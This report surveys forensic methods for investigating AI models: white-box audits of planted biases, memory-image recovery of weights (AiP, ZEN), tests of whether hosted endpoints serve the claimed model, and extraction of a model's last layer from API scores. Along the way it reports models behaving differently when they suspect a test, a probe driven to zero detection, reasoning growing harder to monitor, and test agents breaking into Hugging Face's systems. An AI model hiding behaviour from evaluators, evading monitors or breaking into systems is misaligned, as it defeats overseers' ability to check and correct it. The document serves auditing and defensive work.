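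For each of 163 models, an AI auditor saw ten answers affected by the bias and then had 15 turns to investigate. It could use two of those turns to get a reading from a white-box tool. Another model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5, and the team repeated each audit three times.

Auditors identified the race bias most successfully and the age bias least. When they had no white-box tools, their success correlated strongly with how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The written reasoning is a plausible cause of their success, since auditors could read the bias there instead of inferring it, but the correlation doesn't prove this. The largest providers show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, so an outsider who questions a hosted model may do worse than these auditors.

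The white-box tools were honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens. The lens uses averaged gradients to estimate which words a middle layer's activations are leading toward. On one question about an Asian patient, it showed "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's race. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients can corrupt this average, and describe an improved lens that mostly discards the worst gradients.

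All three tools helped with the race bias, but that bias was already the easiest to find, and an investigator needs the tools most when the written reasoning shows no sign of a bias. With the age bias, steering lowered the score by 0.21.

Wang and colleagues also warn that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that affect what tools can find. They retrained 80 models from an earlier benchmark with a gentler method, keeping each model's hidden decision rule the same. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. But the models with the gender bias revealed less about it when they had kept more of their chat quality. A white-box tool can therefore fail on a test model and work on a less damaged one, or the reverse. This concern applies to AuditBench too, although Sheshadri and colleagues did check whether their models still followed instructions.

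### When the activations changed the answer

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the clearest case for internal access on a leading commercial model, which comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers looked for steering vectors that might represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested, for example by comparing its activations on text introducing fictional and real scenarios. When they steered the model away from these vectors, it mentioned tests less often. With some vectors, it also misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering along random vectors had neither effect, which suggests that the changes didn't come merely from disturbing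 the model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the original tests measured whether the model recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers drew a milder conclusion. Henry reports that they think recognising a test mostly made the model's principles more prominent, and that even under steering the model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios. On either view, a score of zero was a poor guide to how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, and testing more scenarios of the same kind probably wouldn't have revealed this. Re-creating an accident to see how a model responds could have the same problem.

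Sonnet 4.5's suspicion appeared in its written output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for cases where a model's suspicion doesn't. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so the text has to carry information from the activation.

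Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. AI investigators using the tool also beat the baselines on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. This result is better than what white-box tools achieved overall in AuditBench, but it was reported by the team that built the tool. The training also doesn't directly reward texts for being true, so the team checked the tool's findings with other methods.

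Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and found that the comparison helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The method could work for a product built on an open-weight model, if the investigator can obtain the fine-tuned weights as well as the public ones.

Activations can mislead too. Henry points to work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and a developer would normally have both. DeepMind's team has written that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that carry out long tasks, which are often the ones that cause serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The published investigations relied on transcripts, and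 according to Henry, none of them mentions reading activations.

### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

In a more recent assessment on 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work. Over the past year, the team has moved toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

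One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. Another is that questioning models may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the success of black-box auditors in the medical study may not carry over to newer models. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations.

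Despite this urgency, white-box tools may not be dependable. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't know much about how well they work.

### Which questions need the weights

The regulator investigating the financial firm whose assistant steered clients toward a fraudulent product could show that the advice was slanted by asking for advice many times while varying the client and the products. Reading activations would add little. The AuditBench results suggest that even if nobody knew what was wrong with the assistant, the regulator should start with many varied inputs and use activations mainly for ideas about what to ask next.

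The weights matter more for finding out whether the assistant had identified the product as fraudulent when it recommended it. A probe or an activation oracle might find signs of this, and steering could test whether removing them changes the recommendation. Henry notes that storing everything a model computes isn't feasible, so the investigator would have to rerun the original conversation on the same version of the model. The weights would also help an investigator check a developer's claim that it had removed a dangerous ability, or search for an unknown trigger, as in the traffic-sign tests where only the white-box detector succeeded.

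But the weights may not be enough to find out where the behaviour came from. Tracing it to poisoned training examples, as the developer did in this case, also requires the training data.

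## Can investigators recover a model from a device they hold?

Investigators can often recover a model from a device if the device is running and they can copy its memory. Two research tools, AiP and ZEN, recovered every model in their published tests, and ZEN also recovered the code needed to run customised models. However, the researchers deployed all the models themselves on ordinary Linux computers. Newer chips can encrypt memory or block access to it. Neither tool works on a hosted model, because the investigator cannot copy the memory of the machine running it.

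### Stored copies and decompilers

The model may be a file on the disk, so an investigator should look there first. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) lists the traces that popular programs for running open-weight models leave on a personal computer. Two of these programs, Ollama and LM Studio, each keep their model files in a standard folder under the user's home directory, so anyone who copies that folder has the weights.

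Makers of commercial devices may compile their models instead. A compiler turns the layers into machine instructions for the device's processor. For example, a layer that slides a small grid of weights across a picture becomes a set of nested loops. The compiled program doesn't mark where one layer ends and the next begins. DnD (2022) and BTD (2023) are decompilers, which work backwards from such a program to the model. DnD analyses the loops to work out the layer's type and size, and which stored numbers are its weights. BTD uses machine learning to recognise the layers.

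Neither tool works on an encrypted file, because both analyse the file without running it, and its instructions are unrecognisable until the device decrypts them. The decompilers also can't reconstruct layers that the developer invented, because they infer what a layer does from its resemblance to common types. Someone would have to work out what a custom layer does by hand from the machine code.

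*NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a newer decompiler that also observes the program while it runs and uses a language model to interpret the code, which helps it recognise more types of layer. It can handle models whose developers stored the weights as whole numbers to save space, though for these it needs a small amount of training data to estimate the original weights. The recovered model then behaves very similarly to the one on the device but is not an exact copy, so it may be good enough for a backdoor search but less so for a dispute about how the model classified one borderline photograph.

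### Why a running device holds a readable copy

An ordinary processor can't run encrypted code or calculate with encrypted weights, so the device has to decrypt both first, and they stay in memory while the model runs. A memory image, a copy of everything in memory at one moment, therefore contains both, even if the manufacturer encrypted the stored file. It also contains whatever the model has learned since the device was new.

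Memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the investigator has to copy it while the device is running. On Linux, a program called LiME can be loaded into the operating system to copy all of main memory to a file. It also works on Android, and Oygenblik and colleagues list other tools for cars, industrial controllers and small boards such as the Raspberry Pi. However, LiME needs administrator rights, and a manufacturer may have locked the device so that even its owner doesn't have them.

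Many models run on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory, which LiME doesn't copy. For their tests, Oygenblik and colleagues used a debugging feature in NVIDIA's software. When a program starts using the GPU, the software opens a channel, and writing to it stops the program and saves its graphics memory. The feature is easy to use in a laboratory, but it may not be switched on in a product on sale. *CloakLM* (2026) describes attacks in which someone with physical access reads graphics memory directly over the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer. An investigator with lawful possession of the device could in principle do the same.

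### How AiP finds a model in memory

An image of 16 gigabytes of memory contains about 16 billion bytes, and nothing marks where the model is. AiP, the tool from *AI Psychiatry*, finds it in five steps:

1. It finds the Python program that runs the model, using the operating system's list of active programs.
2. It goes through the objects that Python is keeping track of and looks for one that represents a model. The object's type may have a telling name, such as "ResNet", and AiP then checks that the object contains layers. This is the model's root object. It contains pointers, or stored memory addresses, that lead to the layers.
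3. For each layer, it notes the name, dimensions and size of every array of weights, and whether the array is in main or graphics memory.
4. It searches main memory for records of arrays that match these notes. It discards records with broken pointers and records of arrays that the program no longer uses.
5. It follows the pointer in each remaining record to the weights.

Graphics memory alone would be almost useless, because it stores the weights as long runs of numbers with nothing to show where one array ends. The records in main memory give each array's starting address and length. In one of the sign classifiers, for example, the first layer had dimensions of 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. AiP found three records that might have described them. It rejected two because they didn't point into graphics memory and the program no longer used their arrays. The third gave a valid address, so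 the 864 numbers starting there were the layer's weights.

AiP then rehosts the model, which means running it on the investigator's own machine. The recovered pointers no longer work there, because the operating system gives a program new memory addresses each time it starts. So AiP creates an empty model with the same layers. It converts the recovered weights to NumPy arrays, which different machine-learning frameworks can read, and loads them into the empty model. The investigator's computer doesn't need the same operating system as the device. In the tests, models recovered from a Debian Linux machine ran on Windows.

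The memory image may also contain the last input the model received. AiP can extract this input, and Oygenblik and colleagues suggest using it to find out what input format the model expects. After a collision, it might also show exactly which pixels reached the sign classifier, if the investigator made the memory image before the car processed another frame.

### What AiP recovered

The team tested five types of model in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular frameworks for building models. AiP recovered all 30 models, including one with 94.6 million weights in 522 layers.

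| | TensorFlow 2.2 to 2.4 | PyTorch 1.6 to 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Models recovered | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Weights in the largest model | 94.6 million | 60.3 million |
| Invalid arrays discarded per model | 8 to 849 | 0 |
| Recovery time | 17 minutes to 5.9 hours | 1 to 11 minutes |

AiP recovered models faster from PyTorch than from TensorFlow because PyTorch's pointers lead from the model to its weights, while TensorFlow's connections have gaps that AiP has to fill by searching.

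Each of the 30 rehosted models had the same accuracy as the original, to a tenth of a percentage point. Comparing individual answers would have been a stricter test, because two models can have the same accuracy but get different pictures wrong. But this many matches would be very unlikely if recovery had damaged the weights.

AiP also worked on models that were still learning. The team trained two models continuously and made a memory image every five minutes, ten in all. They added poisoned pictures to the training data from the fifth image to the eighth. In the copies of one model, the backdoor's success rate rose from almost zero to 97.9% at the fifth image, and it was still 97.4% after training on clean pictures had resumed. Each copy matched the live model at the time of its image. So if a car's model has kept learning since a collision, a memory image shows the model at the time the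 image is made, which may differ from the model that misread the sign.

According to the paper, AiP needs a separate component for each framework, and for each extra version the team had to add three to five definitions of how that version stores data. This amount of work seems manageable, although the tested versions are now several years old. Georgia Tech, where some of the researchers work, goes further and says that AiP needs no specific knowledge of a model's framework, platform or version. In *Memory Forensics on ML Processes*, Dermendzhiev shows a way to recover a model from PyTorch 2.0 that is similar to AiP's.

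### Why recovered weights may not run

The models in AiP's tests each contained only two to four types of layer, which AiP could rebuild from the standard layers in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The drone in *Achieving Zen* has a custom layer, called an involution, that computes a new small grid of weights for each position in a picture, whereas a standard convolution layer uses the same grid everywhere. AiP recovers the involution layer's weights but not its code, so the ONNX export failed.

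Finding the missing code by hand would mean searching tens of thousands of functions. A decompiler can turn Python's internal instructions back into something like the developer's source code, but Oygenblik and colleagues warn that its output would be full of errors.

The drone is hypothetical. Its figures match those of YoloV5-HIC, a public model that the team trained on pictures taken from drones and ran on an Ubuntu computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. The example therefore shows what ZEN can do with a drone's model once someone has a memory image, but it doesn't show that anyone could get one from a real drone.

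### How ZEN rebuilds a customised model

ZEN starts from the same kind of memory image. It recovers the weights and structure much as AiP does, then rebuilds the rest in five steps:

1. It collects the code of the whole program. Python translates source code into simpler instructions, called byte-code, and keeps these in memory in units called code objects. There is roughly one for each function. ZEN checks each unit for damage, because memory can change while somebody is copying it.
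2. It picks out the code objects that refer to the recovered types of layer, and links each layer to its code. For the drone, only 342 functions remain.
3. It compares the model's structure and code with a library of public base models and chooses the closest.
4. It lists the differences between the recovered code and the base model's code.
5. It changes a running copy of the base model to match.

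The investigator needs the base model because a memory image doesn't contain all the software libraries and settings the recovered model needs. ZEN's solution relies on the fact that developers often build on public models. In a survey the paper cites, at least 89% of participants relied heavily on open-source code. If ZEN can identify the public model, the investigator can download it with everything it needs to run.

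Step 3 is harder than comparing byte-code, because different versions of Python can translate the same source code differently. ZEN first looks for exact matches and drops any base model that shares no identical function with the recovered model. For the remaining base models, it converts the byte-code back into approximate source code and measures how similar the text is. Errors in this conversion matter less because ZEN uses the text only for comparison and runs the original byte-code.

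The drone's model scored 0.82 for structure and 0.98 for code against YoloV5, or 0.94 combined. In the drone's version, ZEN found three changed functions, eight added functions and nine added classes (a class groups related functions and data). The investigator downloads and starts YoloV5. While it runs, ZEN replaces the byte-code of the three changed functions, inserts the new ones and corrects the addresses the functions use to call each other.

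The rebuilt model scored 0.413 on a standard measure of object detection that runs from 0 to 1, the same as the original. The team then attacked it by making small changes to pictures, and 82.3% of the attempts succeeded. This attack needs gradients, so it also confirmed that white-box tools could work on the rebuilt model.

### ZEN's results

Oygenblik and colleagues ran ZEN on the 21 models from their ONNX test, 14 of which were customised. ZEN identified the right base model for each and got all 21 running. The table shows results for six of the customised models. Higher scores are better, except for nanoGPT-LoRA, where the figure is a loss, so lower is better.

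| Customised model | Base model | Code objects changed | Code objects added | Original score | Score after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YoloV5-HIC | YoloV5 | 3 | 8 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| YoloV8-SPD | YoloV8 | 150 | 256 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| ResNet-SE | ResNet | 1 | 4 | 92.88% | 92.88% |
| MobileNetV3 | MobileNetV2 | 3 | 12 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| nanoGPT-LoRA | nanoGPT | 2 | 14 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

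The three nanoGPT models came back with slightly different losses, by up to 0.02. The team says this is because training resumed after recovery.

Recovering the code helped identify the base model as well as run the recovered model. Customised models had an average combined score of 0.72 with their true base models, far above their scores with the others. Structure scores alone would have misidentified the base model for two of the 14. nanoGPT-LoRA, a small language model, scored 0.58 against the image classifier ResNet and only 0.55 against nanoGPT. YoloV8-SPD scored higher against YoloV5 than against YoloV8. Adding the code scores corrected both errors. Code scores also accounted for most of the match in the YoloV10 licence case.

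### How far the tests go

Only 14 of ZEN's 21 identifications were a real test, because those models had been customised. The other seven were base models already in ZEN's library, so it only had to match each fingerprint to another one of the same model. A tool that failed on one customised model in six would still identify all 14 about 8% of the time.

The library also contained the right base model in every case. The team didn't test ZEN on a model whose base is missing. The published method sets no minimum score, so it might name the closest model in the library even if the resemblance is poor. An investigator can add a base model to the library by running it and making a memory image, but first has to think it might be the right one.

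The evidence is weakest for the Llama models. Meta hasn't released their training data, so the team gave each model 100 samples of web text and judged by hand whether its output was reasonable. All of it was, which is why the table lists 100%. A mistake in one layer could make a language model slightly worse without making its text unreasonable, so this test shows that the models ran but not that they were exact copies.

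In a real case, an investigator who still has the device could check the copy more strictly by giving the device and the copy the same inputs and comparing each answer. For the sign classifier, the inputs might be a few hundred photographs, including the one from the crash. The comparison would also help in court if the other side argued that a model rebuilt from a public base and a set of patches was not the one in the car.

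Both tools rely on several assumptions about the device:

- The model runs in Python with a common framework, on a known operating system and GPU. Oygenblik and colleagues believe that their approach would also work for C and C++ programs, but adapting it would take considerable engineering. This is a serious limit for phones and cars, where developers may have compiled the model.
- The memory image is complete, and nobody has tampered with it.
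- The hardware doesn't encrypt memory in a way that interferes with making the image.

The tests also didn't include anyone trying to hide a model. The team argues that renaming layers or adding unused code wouldn't work, because the model still has to call standard functions that the tools can recognise. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. *AI Psychiatry* concedes that someone could defeat AiP by redesigning the software at the GPU level, but sets this aside as too much work. Two years later, *CloakLM* proposed disguising how models are laid out in graphics memory, to defend against attacks that assume a model's weights are stored together in large unbroken blocks. AiP also assumes that each array is in one piece, so this kind of defence could cause it problems.

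No independent group appears to have replicated either tool's results. Oygenblik and colleagues have published AiP's code and offer two sample memory images, but they say they couldn't share the original images because of their size and restrictions on the test systems. They estimate that repeating the recovery experiment would take six days of work, two days of computing and two terabytes of storage, which a university laboratory could manage.

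The underlying techniques are also fairly new. Both tools depend on understanding how Python stores its objects, but Ali, Case and Ahmed (2025) write in *Memory Analysis of the Python Runtime Environment* that research on analysing programs' memory has neglected Python. A court might therefore want evidence from someone other than the tools' inventors that the recovery is reliable.

### How encrypted memory affects recovery

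Chip makers offer two main types of protection, and they affect an investigator very differently.

The simpler one is whole-memory encryption. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Intel (2026) explains that data inside the processor stays readable and that existing software works as before. So a program such as LiME, running on the device with administrator rights, should still produce a readable image. The encryption protects against attacks that bypass the software. In one attack Intel describes, a person chills the memory modules to preserve their contents, then removes and reads them. With whole-memory encryption, they would get only encrypted data.

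This type of memory encryption is already common on hardware that runs models in the field. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, it is on by default for the company's Jetson Orin and Thor boards, which manufacturers use in robots and drones. It probably makes little difference to an investigator who can log in to such a device with full rights. But if the manufacturer has locked the device, the investigator can no longer get around the lock by reading the memory chips.

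The stronger type, called confidential computing, protects a program or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) even from the real machine's administrator. If software outside an Intel-protected virtual machine tries to read its private memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the data. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a similar mode. Edgeless Systems, a company that works on confidential computing, says that data is readable inside the chip but that the chip blocks direct access to its internal memory. According to NVIDIA (2025), one of its newer server GPUs also encrypts data moving between the chip and its separate video memory.

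| Protection | Imaging with administrator rights | Reading the memory chips directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Readable | Readable |
| Whole-memory encryption | Probably readable | Encrypted |
| Confidential virtual machine, from outside | Fixed pattern or no access | Encrypted |
| Confidential virtual machine, from inside | Readable with the help of whoever controls it | Encrypted |

*AI Psychiatry* acknowledges that protected memory is a problem for all forensic tools of this kind, but says AiP would still work if somebody obtained that memory. Obtaining it is difficult. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that attackers with physical access and control of the operating system can defeat current protections. An investigator who did this would alter the evidence in order to read it, and would need to justify that in court.

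Confidential computing is mainly a feature of server processors and data-centre GPUs, so most cars, drones and phones probably don't use it for their models. That could change. *AI Psychiatry* cites research designs for running models inside protected memory on small devices, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that companies can move any model into protected memory on its server chips without changing their code. If device makers get an equally easy option, they may use it to keep rivals from copying their models, which would also keep investigators out.

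### Why this doesn't reach a hosted model

If the regulator investigating the financial firm's assistant made a memory image of a customer's laptop, the image would contain text from the conversation but none of the model's weights. The firm's own computers wouldn't contain them either, because another company hosts the model.

A hosted model's weights are in the memory of the hosting company's servers, where the same methods might work. But the investigator would need the company's permission or a legal order, and would have to find a server still running the right version. If the servers use confidential computing, even the hosting company can't read the model's memory from outside. Schwarz and Rossow point out in *00SEVen* that existing methods of inspecting virtual machines from outside therefore don't work. Their alternative places a forensic program inside the protected virtual machine,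 but only the machine's owner can use it. That owner is usually the developer or a company working with the developer.

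## What can be learned about a hosted model from its answers alone?

An investigator can test whether a hosted model still behaves the same way by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy or with its own saved answers. If the interface also returns probabilities, the investigator may be able to work out the size of the model's internal layers. The answers don't show what changed or why, and a provider that recognises the test queries can send them to a different model.

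### Is it still the same model?

If the regulator starts testing the financial firm's assistant three months after the unauthorised transaction, the model may have changed while keeping the same name. The provider (the company that runs the model, which may not be its developer) could have replaced or compressed the weights, or retired the model and redirected its traffic to another. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account of the case, the regulator saves transcripts and the reported version names, then learns that the model has already changed.

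Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. They queried 189 endpoints (addresses where one provider serves one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at a steady rate, an endpoint would have a 19% chance of changing within three months. At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate, the chance would be 42%. They found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

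The count includes new chips and serving software as well as new weights, because the test can't tell them apart. When the team asked four providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

A change in a model's answers sometimes has a public explanation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) traced one change to an entry in the changelog of Together AI, a model provider. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Answers can also change while the weights stay the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

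If the user bought access through a reseller, the model name may have been wrong from the start. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of medical exam questions right through the official service, while the resellers' versions got about 37%. A fingerprint match doesn't prove which model was running, but an investigator who trusted the name could blame the wrong developer.

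### What version attestation would have to prove

A version name in a response proves little, because the provider writes it. The version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want would have to verify the model version and settings behind the harmful output, the state of any document store the model drew on, and the serving context. The same weights can give different advice if someone has edited a document or the provider has routed the request differently.

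Several designs from 2026 cover part of this:

- *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed link between a request and the complete answer. This would show that nobody had altered a transcript, but not which weights produced it or whether there was a hidden prompt.
- *KNOX* (2026) describes hardware that signs a hash of the weights, the input and the output. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes, so the provider could not swap models unnoticed.
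- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a mathematical proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor, using the model's published identifier, the request and the answer. The proof would not reveal the weights.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) also uses proofs that keep the weights confidential. The main obstacle to this approach has been the computation required. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper cites an earlier system that took several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

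A signed hash shows that two answers came from the same weights, but someone still has to establish which release those weights belong to. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) therefore calls for ways to distribute and verify the hashes of models. The hardware also has to sign each answer when the model gives it, so signing can't help with an incident from before the provider installed the hardware.

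### Comparing two sets of answers

Without attestation, an investigator can use statistics to compare the served model with a reference copy. A single pair of answers isn't enough, because language models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed collecting many answers to the same prompts from both models and measuring the distance between the two sets:

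distance = S(reference, reference) + S(served, served) − 2 × S(reference, served)

Here S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If the models are the same, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero.

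Suppose the prompt asks for a yes or no, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference copy answers "yes" three times and "no" once, and the served model answers "yes" once and "no" three times. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.5. Between the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, so the average is 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

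To test whether 0.25 is large, the software ignores the labels "reference" and "served" and randomly splits the eight answers into two new sets of four. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a distance at least as large as the real one. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 do, so the p-value is 0.49 and the difference could easily be chance. With 20 answers from each model in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.004.

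In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. An audit cost under a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. Together AI's endpoints all passed.

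Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the test doesn't show whether a provider compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings.

### Newer tests and their costs

Later tests need fewer queries or less from the provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the suspect endpoint only once. They then generate many answers to it on their own copy of the model, score all the answers, including the endpoint's, by how predictable the words are to that copy, and find where the endpoint's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly if the models are the same, but tend to bunch up if the endpoint runs a compressed version. The prompts look like ordinary use, which makes the test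 harder for a provider to spot.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) test a hosted model without a local copy, using token probabilities from a trusted endpoint instead. They send 12 fixed prompts to the suspect endpoint 50 times each, request one token each time, and compare the token frequencies with the trusted endpoint's probabilities. They tested seven ways of reaching a DeepSeek model. The official service passed and all six outside providers failed.

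The table compares the cost of these tests with LLMmap, which looks for the closest match among known models, and with the two methods from Chauvin's teams, which compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. The figures in the first four rows come from Wu and colleagues.

| Test | Queries to the suspect endpoint | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 per test, ten tests per verdict | As many answers from a reference |
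| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | A local copy and 10,000 answers from it |
| LLMmap | 3 to 8 | About 1,200 queries to each known model, to train a classifier |
| Wu and colleagues | 600, one token each | A trusted endpoint that returns probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10, one token each | Probabilities from the endpoint, 10 earlier answers |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15, one token each | 250 earlier answers to specially chosen prompts |

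A test that needs fewer queries isn't necessarily better, because the tests detect different things. LLMmap needs few queries because it only has to tell known models apart, and methods of this kind are often designed to ignore small changes. An investigator who wants to know whether the developer adjusted a model after an incident needs a test that detects small changes.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

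Zhang and colleagues checked two of these tests on endpoints they had set up themselves, half of which secretly ran a different model.

| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |

If half of the endpoints in a real investigation were substitutes, about one in six of those that passed Gao and colleagues' test would be substitutes. The experiment covered only three substitutions, each with an entirely different model or mode, so the test could miss a lightly fine-tuned model more often.

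A failure doesn't show that the served model is worse or more dangerous. Wu and colleagues found little connection between how much an endpoint differed from the official one and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions.

Passing a test on one day also doesn't rule out problems on another. In a second test with longer answers, Wu and colleagues ran each DeepSeek endpoint 20 times. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven providers but the second-largest maximum. If a provider sometimes sends requests to a faulty server, the harmful answer may have come from that server while most of the test answers come from a good one. A faulty server that handles 1% of requests would produce only two or three of 250 test answers.

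A dishonest provider can exploit the same weakness by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. It can also send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model, and it has a stronger reason to do so after an incident. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-only test works reliably against a provider determined to evade it.

### When there is no reference copy

Tests that use a local copy require someone outside the developer to be able to run the model, which is possible for Llama but not for Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. If the suspect is a reseller, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference. *KBF* (2026) reports testing 16 commercial endpoints this way, with reference answers taken from live services. But this doesn't help an investigator who suspects that the developer changed the model, because the only available reference is the model under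 suspicion.

The remaining option is to compare the model's current answers with ones saved earlier. The 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests, compares the averages from two periods, and shuffles the period labels to get a p-value. On some test models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

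Many endpoints return no probabilities, so the 2026 method uses only the text. It looks for prompts where the model's two best next tokens are almost exactly tied. It then sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, as low as possible. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ and a temperature T, the odds are:

P(token 1) / P(token 2) = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's score, z₁, by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds in its favor become e^0.01, or about 1.01 to 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the second token almost never appears.

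The method samples each of five such prompts three times. With an unchanged model, each prompt has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same token all three times, so one prompt isn't enough to show a change. If the samples are independent, the chance that all five prompts do this is 1 in 1,024. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the one that Together AI had announced. They found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

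A regulator or a large customer could use these methods to monitor a model cheaply, but they would have to start before the incident. An ordinary log is a poor substitute because it usually contains one answer to each question, while Gao and colleagues' test needs several answers to the same prompt to measure how much they normally vary. The investigator would also have to resend the old prompts with the original settings and instructions. If the test shows that the model has changed, only the provider can restore the earlier version.

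### Inferring a model's width and last layer

Probabilities can also reveal something about a model's structure. A language model's last layer works like the sign classifier's: it multiplies a list of activations, called the hidden vector, by a fixed matrix of weights. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Suppose the hidden vector h has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The first two tokens' scores are the two numbers in h, and the third token's score is their sum. A hidden vector of (2, 3) gives scores of 2, 3 and 5. The third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so someone who sees enough scores can tell that they depend on only two independent numbers, without seeing h. That count is the length of h, which is called the model's width.

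The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a width of 4,096, so after 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts, every new list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

The scores also reveal W, but not completely. If every weight in W were twice as large and every number in h half as large, the scores would be the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix G:

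W × h = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h)

An outsider can't tell W from W × G, so they recover the last layer only up to a linear change.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models, with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Recovered for $12 |
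| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Not attempted, estimated at $12 |
| Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Recovered, but withheld at OpenAI's request | Not attempted, estimated at $2,000 and $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones after allowing for the linear change.

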